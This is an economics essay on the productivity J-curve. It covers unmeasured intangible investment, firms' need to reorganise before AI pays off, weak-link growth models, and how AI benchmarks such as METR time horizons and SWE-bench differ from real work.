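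Real statistics contain one more error. Statisticians can observe wages, but they find it hard to observe what capital earns, so they usually assume that capital earns whatever labour doesn't. Some of the income they attribute to machines then belongs to hidden capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues correct for this and also assume that hidden and visible capital grow at the same rate. That gives the version they apply to data:

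true growth = (1 − η) × measured growth + η × (growth of I − growth of K)

Suppose hidden investment is 5% of everything produced and grows by 8% a year, while capital grows by 3%. If measured productivity growth is 1%, true productivity growth is 1.2%. If the growth of hidden investment slows to 3%, true productivity growth is 0.95%, close to the official figure, even though hidden investment is still 5% of output. Hidden investment substantially distorts measured productivity growth only if it is large and growing faster than the capital stock.

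### Adding up what firms spend

To use the formula, economists need a figure for hidden investment. The more direct way to get one is to add up spending. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2006), in *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth*, did this for American business from the 1950s to 2003. They sorted the spending into three groups:

- computerised information, which is mostly software
- innovative property, which includes scientific research but also the development of films and new financial products
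- economic competencies, meaning brands, staff training and the organisation of the firm

They then estimated how much of each type of spending creates something that lasts more than a year. The share was about 60% for advertising, because some advertisements, such as those for a week's sale, have no lasting value. They took their training figures from surveys of employers, and estimated organisational capital from the revenue of management consultants and the number and pay of executives.

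Each year's stock is that year's investment plus whatever remains of the previous year's stock:

stock this year = investment this year + (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year

Corrado and colleagues admit that little is known about depreciation. They assumed that research loses 20% of its value a year, software 33% and brands 60%. For training and organisation they averaged the rates for research and brands to get 40%. At that rate, $100 spent on reorganising a department is worth less than $8 after five years. If the true rate were 20%, the same steady spending would support a stock twice as large, so the estimate of organisational capital depends heavily on the assumed rate.

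By one estimate, American firms invested about $1 trillion in intangibles in 1999, roughly as much as they invested in buildings and equipment. The national accounts still omitted about $800 billion a year of this investment in 2003, although statisticians have since added research and development to them. Including the missing investment would have raised measured business output by 12% in 2000–2003, compared with about 5% fifty years earlier. Training and organisation together formed the largest category of intangible investment.

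Counting spending on intangibles as investment raised measured growth in output per hour by about a fifth in 1973–1995 and a ninth in 1995–2003. It also reduced the share of that growth attributed to total factor productivity, because some of what had looked like technical progress now counted as the return on intangible capital.

The method works best for things that firms buy. For the insurer that spent $3 million on deploying an AI system, it would count the consultants' $1 million fee and perhaps some formal training. It would miss most of the time that claims staff spent cleaning up old files, because the in-house organisational work that Corrado and colleagues count is mainly that of executives.

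### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

The other method uses stock market data to calculate Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. If investors price firms correctly and the books list every asset, q should be about 1. If investors value a company at $300 million and its books show $100 million of assets, either the investors are wrong or the company owns something that the books leave out.

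Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that hidden assets come bundled with visible ones, so that a firm which spends a dollar on software also spends something on training and redesign. A firm's value is then the sum of its visible assets, each multiplied by a factor that includes its hidden companions:

market value = λ₁ × K₁ + λ₂ × K₂ + …

K₁, K₂ and so on are types of visible capital, and a statistical regression across many firms estimates the factors λ. A factor of 1 for buildings means that buildings come with no unrecorded capital. A factor of 2 for research means that each dollar of research capital comes with another dollar of unrecorded capital. That extra dollar may include the disruption a firm suffers while installing something new, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues count as an intangible asset because a competitor would have to go through the same disruption to catch up.

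The estimates come from about 268,000 observations of listed American companies from 1962 to 2017. The factor for total assets was almost exactly 1, as the theory predicts. The factor for research ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, depending on the control variables.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no comparable company data on computers and software, the assets that matter most for their argument. They instead used a factor of 10, which implies $9 of hidden investment for every visible dollar. They drew on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. That estimate had a standard error of $4, so values from about $4 to $20 are compatible with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried factors of 5, 3 and 2, the last of which implies only $1 of hidden investment per visible dollar. They report that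 the correction for software is smaller at those values but still noticeable and growing.

### How large the corrections are

The correction for research is small. It puts productivity at the end of 2017 1.6% below the official level. Firms have invested in research at a steady rate for decades, so the uncounted output and the uncounted input roughly cancel. A large stock of unmeasured capital is therefore not enough to produce a J-curve.

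Correcting for the unmeasured intangible investment that accompanies hardware raises the estimated level of productivity by 3.2% at the end of 2016. Hardware investment has slowed, so official figures have overstated productivity growth in some recent years. Software accounts for most of the correction, adding 12.4% by the beginning of 2017, because firms kept increasing their software investment faster than their other investment. Leaving out software-related intangibles made official statistics understate annual productivity growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points in the late 1990s. This error was near zero in 2010 and had risen to 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

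With these corrections, total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the later figure to the intangibles that accompany hardware and software.

Correcting for unmeasured intangible investment does not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Official growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 percentage points. Corrected growth fell from 2.20% to 0.71%, a drop of 1.49 points. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if official figures had understated growth by more after 2004, but the understatement shrank from 0.57 points a year to 0.31.

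Crouzet and Eberly (2021), in *Intangibles, markups, and the measurement of productivity growth*, give measurement a bigger role. They consider missing intangibles together with rising markups, the margins between firms' prices and their costs. Each can make measured productivity growth too low, and each reinforces the other's effect. They estimate that together the two could account for between a third and two thirds of the decline.

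Unmeasured investment also fits the timing of the Solow paradox poorly. Solow made his remark in 1987, but in the corrected figures the gap for hardware is most noticeable in the 1990s, and the J-curve for software begins in that decade. When Chad Syverson presented the research of Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2022, he pointed out that computers made up only about 5% of business equipment by the late 1980s, and half that ten years earlier. Perhaps there were too few computers to make much difference to the economy, in which case the paradox would reflect a delay in real benefits as well as a flaw in the statistics.

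Brynjolfsson and colleagues could make only a rough calculation for AI. American GDP grew by 2.17% a year in 2010–2017, compared with 2.72% in 2000–2007, and the difference of 0.55 points was worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies were investing between $26 billion and $39 billion a year in AI at the time, so unmeasured investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount to account for the gap. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms spent far less on AI. They concluded that the effect was small but growing.

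Their calculation probably understates the hidden investment needed to take 0.55 points off growth in 2017. Hidden investment would have had to rise by $107 billion during that year, not just total $107 billion. In the worked example, steady redesign spending of 1 a year lowers the level of measured output but hardly affects its growth after the first few years. Syverson's 2022 talk included a similar estimate for Australia, which avoided this problem by looking at the level of GDP. If each dollar of the country's $1.9 billion of AI investment came with $5 of hidden investment, GDP was about 0.4% higher than the official figure. The $5 is an assumption, so the 0.4% illustrates the possible effect rather than measuring it.

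### Weak points in the estimates

The share-price method relies on investors valuing firms correctly. Suppose a company has $40 billion of buildings, $6 billion of software and a market value of $100 billion. An economist who subtracts the buildings at cost would attribute the other $60 billion to software. The factor is 10, and the company appears to have $54 billion of hidden capital. If its market value then falls by 30% while its know-how stays the same, only $30 billion is left for software, so the factor drops to 5 and the hidden capital to $24 billion.

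Averaging over thousands of firms reduces this problem, but it can't correct for a bubble that lifts the whole market, and bubbles are likely when a new technology is spreading. The estimated factor for research varied a good deal from year to year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues held the factor for software constant, so each year's prices don't affect the calculation, but they still took it from research based on market values.

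Market power creates a similar problem, because the model assumes perfect competition. A firm with few rivals can charge high prices, and investors will pay for those profits even if the firm has no hidden assets. The regression would count the extra market value as intangible capital.

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. It found that official statistics understated annual productivity growth in the United States by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software. With research and organisational capital included, the gap reached 1.6 points in 2019. In Germany and Britain the error from software mostly stayed below 0.4 points, and in Japan the curve was almost flat. If these estimates are right, the United States is further ahead of Europe and Japan than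 official figures suggest. But the peak estimate for American software is twice the 0.7 points that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found for the years after 2006, so the size of the correction is uncertain even for the country economists have studied most.

Their procedure also relied heavily on judgement. Some of the estimated factors were below 1, which would mean that investors valued a dollar of software at less than a dollar and that hidden investment was negative. Bounfour and colleagues treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the estimate for all five countries combined, which was above 1, so every country was guaranteed to have some hidden capital. They report that their conclusions did not change when they set the factors to exactly 1, which means no hidden capital.

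The assumption that hidden and visible capital grow at the same rate probably makes the corrections too large. In the J-curve account, firms build up new hidden assets unusually fast. If they do, the hidden stock should soon grow faster than the stock of buildings and machines, and statisticians would overstate productivity growth by more than the simplified formula allows. Corrado and colleagues' figures imply that intangible capital earns about 15% of business income. If the hidden stock earned that share and grew two percentage points a year faster than visible capital, true productivity growth would be 0.3 points lower than the formula gives, a difference as large as the whole software correction for the end of 2016.

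A third problem makes the corrections too small. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, the regression can detect hidden capital only if it accompanies something visible, and what is visible depends on accounting conventions. Crouzet and Eberly point out that an energy company's oil platforms always appear among its physical assets, while an online retailer's platform does not always do so. A firm that rents AI by the month may have no asset on its books alongside its redesign work. Bounfour and colleagues allow for rented software by treating a small part of every firm's overheads as software investment, but they take the proportion from a survey of Japanese companies and apply it to all five countries.

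Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, measure intangible investment using Belgian tax records instead of share prices. Belgian firms must report how much they sell to each business customer, so the researchers could work out what each firm bought from software companies, designers, trainers and consultants between 2002 and 2019. They identified years in which a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on intangibles, then compared these firms with others that had their own burst of spending at least seven years later.

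Bijnens and colleagues found that the usual method understated the investing firms' productivity by about 3% over seven years, when measured productivity was growing by about 1% a year. The effect was strongest in small and young firms, which they think need more time to adapt. This is good evidence that the downward part of the J exists and isn't a product of stock market prices. The understatement lasted for the whole seven years, though, so the later overstatement must take longer to appear in a typical firm. The tax records also leave out work that firms do for themselves. The researchers added in-house research from a separate survey, but they had no similar data on staff who redesign their own departments.

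### What the J-curve leaves open

By February 2026 the J-curve had entered the public debate about AI and productivity, as Ma (2026) noted. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggested that the economy may be on the descending part of the curve. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes a J-curve as "really an error in measuring total factor productivity". Correcting the error changes the estimate of how much firms produced in a given year, but it doesn't imply that AI will arrive later.

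In the worked example, true productivity grows by 2% every year, so there is no delay. When a technology does raise productivity late, the delay comes from the time firms need to reorganise, which the J-curve formula leaves out. A forecaster predicting published GDP still needs the correction, because a correct forecast of 2% growth would have seemed far too optimistic in year 1 and far too pessimistic in year 2.

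A dip in productivity also doesn't guarantee a later gain. Firms may be building valuable unmeasured assets, they may be wasting their time, or something unrelated may have gone wrong. Share prices can't show in advance which explanation is right, because they reflect what investors expect the new processes to earn.

A later rebound is also weaker evidence of successful investment than it appears. Suppose the redesign in the example fails and adds nothing to output. Measured growth is still −1% in year 1, then rises to 4.1% in year 2 because firms cut their redesign work from 3 to 1 and return to their usual business. With a successful redesign, growth in year 2 would have been 4.7%. The published figures are similar in both cases, but if the redesign was worthless, firms produced only 99 in year 1, and adding 3 to correct for hidden investment would introduce an error.

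## Why firms must reorganise before a new technology pays

A firm can buy a technology and get little from it for years because it has not yet changed how it works. Correcting the statistics does not shorten that delay. A forecaster predicting when AI will make insurers more productive has to estimate how long they will take to reorganise.

### Changes that pay only together

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the standard explanation in a 1990 article on modern manufacturing. They pointed out that firms have to make many choices at once, and that the choices have to fit each other. A factory that buys flexible machinery also has to reassign jobs, renegotiate with suppliers, and change who receives which information and what it rewards people for. Economic models usually leave out this coordination problem and treat a firm as if it could pick the best combination of machines and workers at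 no cost. Bontadini and colleagues describe organisational capital as the accumulated value of solving the problem.

Suppose the insurer can buy an AI system that reads claims, let small claims through without a supervisor's signature, and pay adjusters for accuracy on hard claims instead of a bonus for each claim they close.

| What the insurer changes | Effect on yearly profit |
|---|---|
| AI system only | −$1 million |
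| Approval rules and pay only | −$1 million |
| AI system and approval rules | −$0.5 million |
| All three | +$4 million |

If an insurer buys only the AI system, supervisors still sign off every claim, so the insurer pays for a licence and saves no time. If it also changes the approval rules but keeps the old bonuses, adjusters hold on to the easy claims that the system could settle. If it changes the rules and the bonuses without buying the system, nobody catches mistakes in small claims.

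Economists call choices complements when making one raises the return on the others. Here the AI system loses $1 million if nothing else changes and adds $5 million if the other two changes are already in place. A manager who tried the system for a year and changed nothing else would reasonably conclude that it didn't work.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, describe a real manufacturer of medical products that they call MacroMed. It bought computer-controlled machinery that could switch quickly between products, but its workers kept their old habits and the results were poor. Managers eventually set up the equipment at a new site with young, hand-picked staff who had never learned the old methods. Productivity rose so much that the managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Competitors could buy similar machines, but would still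 have had to work out how to run them.

### What studies of computers in firms found

Case studies can't show how common this is. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, And The Demand For Skilled Labor*, looked for the same pattern in a few hundred large American firms, combining figures on each firm's computers with a survey of its managers about how the firm organised work. They found evidence that computers, reorganised workplaces and new products went together, and that firms with all three were more productive than the separate effects would predict. Computers also raised the demand for skilled workers more in firms that had reorganised.

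The productivity result needs some caution. According to *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, a later study of the same question, Bresnahan and colleagues were mainly interested in skilled labour and examined productivity only in passing. The gain is useful for a large company but far from transformative. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that firms in the top half for both computer investment and decentralised decision-making were about 5% more productive on average than firms in the top half for only one of them.

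Share prices suggest a larger effect. Brynjolfsson and Yang, in *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, studied more than 1,000 American firms over eight years and found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with up to $10 of market value, the highest figure for any type of capital. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002), in *Intangible assets*, extended the work to cover 1987–1997 and estimated about $12, the figure that later research on the J-curve relied on.

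They also had data on how some of the firms organised their work. Firms that used teams and left more decisions to individual workers had higher market values, and firms that combined these practices with heavy investment in computers had disproportionately higher ones. This suggests that the extra value did not come from computers alone.

These studies compare firms that chose to reorganise with firms that did not, so other differences between the firms may explain part of the results. For example, a firm that is already successful can afford both computers and new working practices. In a working-paper version, Brynjolfsson and the same co-authors report that their results generally became stronger when they controlled for this kind of reverse causality. Good management is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a capable manager might buy computers, reorganise the firm and also please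 investors for unrelated reasons.

Evidence that computers and reorganisation work best together also gives little indication of how long reorganisation takes. Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied the timing in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, growth in a firm's computer capital contributed about as much to output as an ordinary investment of the same cost would, but over five to seven years it contributed up to five times as much. They concluded that firms needed years to make the investments that go with computers.

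Part of that difference may come from errors in the data on computers, which distort year-to-year changes more than changes over seven years and so would make the short-run effect look too small. Even so, a gain that keeps growing for five years or more is what one would expect if firms bought computers quickly and reorganised slowly.

### AI producers and AI users

The studies of computers treat all firms alike, but Bontadini and colleagues, in their preliminary draft of April 2026, divide the economy into AI-producing and AI-using sectors because they expect the two to develop at different speeds.

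Companies that produce AI use it to write code and develop new models. This makes them more productive, which lowers the price of AI, so they use more of it and become more productive again. The rest of the economy is affected only through the falling price, which lets firms such as insurers and hospitals buy more capable AI each year without contributing to its improvement.

Firms that use AI have to build organisational capital before they can use it productively. Like AI producers, they have a feedback loop, in which better processes make AI more useful and so make further process redesign more worthwhile. Bontadini and colleagues expect this loop to be weaker and slower than the producers' loop, leaving a lasting gap between what AI could do for users and what it actually does. Bontadini and colleagues' equation for AI producers leaves out organisational capital, although those companies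 also have to arrange their research around their own tools.

Cheaper AI may not help a firm that has not reorganised. Suppose an insurer spends $40 of staff time on each claim and 20 cents on having AI read it. If the price of AI falls by 90%, the insurer saves 18 cents per claim, less than half a percent of the cost. It can save far more by changing what the staff do, but it has to make that change itself, however cheap AI becomes.

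How much a shortage of organisational capital matters depends on how easily AI can make up for it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, a firm needs both inputs in fixed proportions, so extra AI is useless without extra organisational capital. At an elasticity of one, the inputs combine as a geometric mean, the square root of their product, and growth in either always helps. Between zero and one, extra AI helps at first, but the gains shrink towards nothing.

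Suppose the AI available to firms triples every year and their organisational capital grows by 20% a year. If the two combine as a geometric mean, useful AI input grows by about 90% a year, since √(3 × 1.2) ≈ 1.9. If neither can substitute for the other at all, useful AI input grows by 20% a year, however good the AI becomes.

| How AI and organisational capital combine | Growth of useful AI input in year 1 | Growth in year 5 | Years until it is ten times as large |
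|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational capital makes no difference | 200% | 200% | 2.1 |
| Geometric mean (elasticity 1) | 90% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Elasticity 0.5, equal weights | 71% | 22% | 8.8 |
| Each strictly required (elasticity 0) | 20% | 20% | 12.6 |

A compute-based forecast that ignores organisational capital corresponds to the top row. Its date is a year and a half too early if the true relationship is a geometric mean, and more than ten years too early if each input is strictly required.

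In the row for an elasticity of 0.5, useful AI input grows by 71% in the first year, close to the figure for the geometric mean. By the fifth year, growth has fallen almost to the rate at which firms build organisational capital, and even unlimited AI would raise useful input by only about 1%. A forecast that extended the first year's growth would therefore be far too high.

The elasticity also determines which trend a forecaster should study. When each input is strictly required, faster progress in AI doesn't change the date, but if organisational capital grew by 30% a year instead of 20%, the wait would fall from 12.6 years to 8.8. With a geometric mean, both trends affect the date.

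Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI. The studies of computers suggest that organisation and technology are complements, but they don't show how strong the relationship is, and organisational capital is hard to measure. Bontadini and colleagues use a proxy for it, and their early estimates are consistent with firms having built too little of it so far.

### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that are still slow act as weak links and limit total output. In the model, firms do each task with people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and automation raises growth because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

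They ask what would happen if machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited quantities while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, and σ (the Greek letter sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of GDP. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did half of all paid human work, worth about a third of GDP, output would grow by a factor of (1.5)^(0.3/0.7), a gain of roughly 19% (Jones and Tonetti give 18%). Even if machines did 95% of tasks in unlimited quantities, output would be only about 3.6 times as large.

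The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. If AI did that same third of GDP, output would rise by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, more than triple with an elasticity of 0.75, and become infinite with an elasticity of one.

The formula also assumes that output from the remaining tasks doesn't change. In the example, half of the workforce has lost its work and is idle. If all of them moved into the remaining jobs, doubling the labour there without extra machines, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Moving them would require new job designs and a great deal of training, so most of this extra gain depends on organisational capital.

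Jones and Tonetti base their figure of 0.3 on research into how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Most of those estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between machines and workers. They also point to income from computers, which rose from about 3.7% of business output to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. When something becomes abundant and people spend a smaller share of income on it, other things are probably holding back output. This is good evidence about computers but weaker evidence about AI, because computers could never do most of the tasks that held back output.

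Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern across American business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. It makes no visible difference for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do everything. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

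Both versions depend on how quickly firms have automated work in the past. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list tasks and judge which ones firms had automated in each decade. The tool estimated that the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. In the computer industry, the annual rate was 4.2%.

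The results depend heavily on these estimates. In the baseline, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

In the model, firms have no organisational capital and switch from people to machines as soon as machines are cheaper. But the historical rate of automation comes from real firms, which had to redesign jobs and retrain staff, so it already includes any delays this caused. Adding several more years for reorganisation to a forecast that uses this rate would count the same delay twice. In a compute-based forecast such as GATE, the rate of automation comes from AI capability instead, so the forecast leaves out the delay.

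In a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones adds that the dangers of AI may come sooner, because damage to a single link can be very harmful. An attacker using AI against the financial system, for example, does not need any bank to reorganise first.

### Is double-digit growth plausible soon?

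Moll and Imas use limits of this kind to defend their baseline of 4–5% growth a year over the next 10 to 15 years. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and say they are not making a forecast. They also do not think economic theory rules out explosive growth. A textbook model produces it with a few changes, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits the return on more machines.

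Full automation removes the limit that the number of workers sets on growth, but double-digit growth still depends on other assumptions, such as how productive machines are and how much firms reinvest. In an invented example, machines do all the work, every $3 of machines produces $1 of output a year, firms reinvest 30% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Investment then adds 10% to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 5%, so the stock and total output both grow by 5% a year. For growth to reach 15%, machines would have to be twice as productive or firms would have to reinvest 60% of output.

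Moll and Imas list five conditions for double-digit growth and argue that all of them must hold:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

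Slow reorganisation mainly affects the condition that automation is fast. The condition about spending matters because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If machine-made goods are 20% of spending and their output grows by 50% a year, they add 10 percentage points to GDP growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 5%, the same output growth adds 2.5 points, however well firms are organised.

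Moll has staked $40,000 on the argument. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll's side wins unless real US GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only above the previous peak, so recovery from a deep recession would not be enough. Moll's side put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At those odds, betting on explosive growth is worthwhile for anyone who thinks it more than 20% likely, so MacAskill's side need not expect it to happen. The bet also tests only the extreme case. If growth peaked at 12%, Moll would win even though the 4–5% baseline had proved far too low.

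Several replies accept that weak links exist. GATE also has weak links, but Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little automation it needs to produce very fast growth. With its default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI has automated roughly 50–70%. The results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because GATE's default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6 rather than 0.3, and partly because GATE automates tasks much faster.

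Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In its fast scenario, AI is doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers are unemployed. In its middle scenario, which matches what the median American adult expects, GDP in 2030 is 8% higher and cognitive employment 4% lower. The scenarios show what would follow from a given pace of automation, but not how likely that pace is.

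Other critics think Jones and Tonetti assume too slow a pace. Coey objects that nothing in their model is specific to AI. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The fastest scenario discussed there reaches 13% by 2040, higher than in the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

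The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection in a conversation with Imas, who expects spending to shift towards the "relational sector", where customers value a service partly because a person provides it. People would remain scarce there, however cheap everything else became. Patel doubts that services people provide for each other could ever be a large part of an economy in which machines can do all physical work. If he is right, measured growth could stay high even if some services never improved.

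The objection about pace seems the strongest, because the record of machines that could do only some tasks is a poor guide to AI that may be able to do most of them, possibly including reorganising the firm. But the objection also depends on firms handing over work as soon as AI can do it. In the earlier GATE example, AI took four years to take over half of the tasks that people still did, or about 17% a year by Jones and Tonetti's measure. That is ten times the historical rate in American business and four times the rate in the computer industry.

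Starting from 5% of tasks, AI would therefore reach Potlogea and Ho's 30% threshold in less than two years at GATE's pace, about seven at the computer industry's and about 18 at the historical average. At the slower rates, growth would also be lower when AI reached the threshold, since much of the growth in GATE comes from how fast AI takes over new tasks.

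## Data and context that benchmark tasks already include

The case for expecting AI to spread faster than earlier technologies starts from what AI can already do, and most evidence of its abilities comes from benchmarks. Benchmark scores leave out the preparation a firm has to do itself, such as gathering its files and deciding what counts as a correct result. This omission matters more when the necessary information isn't in a form AI can use, or when good results are hard to tell from bad ones.

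### What a time horizon measures

Several forecasts extend the trend in time horizons, which METR measures in three steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first pays software engineers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p:

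horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 98% horizon of 49 minutes. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note by one of the original study's main authors, points out that tasks where mistakes are costly and hard to spot are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot yet measure horizons that strict, because a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than its whole suite contained.

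The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

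*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase in task length from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth in time horizons may therefore have been easy to achieve.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks to its suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

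METR designs its tasks so that someone with no background knowledge can start immediately. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Most real work also draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with existing code, and tacit knowledge (know-how that people haven't written down). Suppose a freelancer needs two hours to find out why an insurer's payment program rejects certain claims, but an employee who helped write the program needs 20 minutes. An AI with a two-hour horizon then has a 50% chance of saving that employee 20 minutes.

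As of January 2026, METR's suite also had no tasks that required the AI to work with a person over several rounds, although most projects that take people months require this. The note's author therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could finish a three-year project alone or would need a manager's regular feedback.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

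### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows how far a test score can differ from the judgment of the people who would use the result. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems, each with automatic tests, from real open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for the study. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

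The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR measured the AI against that figure instead of 100%. Even with this adjustment, the AI's pass rate on the automatic tests was 24 percentage points higher than its acceptance rate among maintainers, who would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which are part of its organisational capital.

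METR does not conclude that the AI was incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the faults, and the newest model in the study was from September 2025.

Missing context can also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that the coding problems in such benchmarks grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the written description does not always match the tests. Some tests are so strict that they reject good solutions. This was rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

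### Very large tasks that are easy to check

When people have prepared a task unusually well, AI can do far more than METR's figures suggest. In early 2026 a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated AI's 50% time horizon on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. The estimate was about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. The researcher had expected a factor of about 4 and thought a factor well over 100 was plausible.

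Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering) describes an experiment with a program that coordinates AI agents and keeps them working. The researchers gave it two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour, a hard problem in AI research and several smaller tasks. They spent one or two hours writing guidance about goals, measurements and tools, and occasionally reminded the AI of its priorities. Much of the guidance was reusable.

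On the software projects, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. On the research problem, where progress depended on good ideas, it did a few days' to a little over a week's worth. The researcher judged the results alone and did not name the tasks, so nobody else can check the factor of 20. The researcher also relied on other demonstrations, including a compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself and results that METR and Epoch AI had not yet published.

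Those results became a formal benchmark, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, in which an AI has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. Models may have seen some of the original programs during training. But they succeeded on several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they had memorised, so memorisation probably does not explain most of the results. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56%, the best at the time, and that every model failed the most complex tasks.

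An existing program is an unusually complete specification. Its developers have already decided how it should behave, and an AI can run it to see the right answer for any input. An insurer has no comparable specification for its claims department unless its staff have written down their decisions and the reasons for them.

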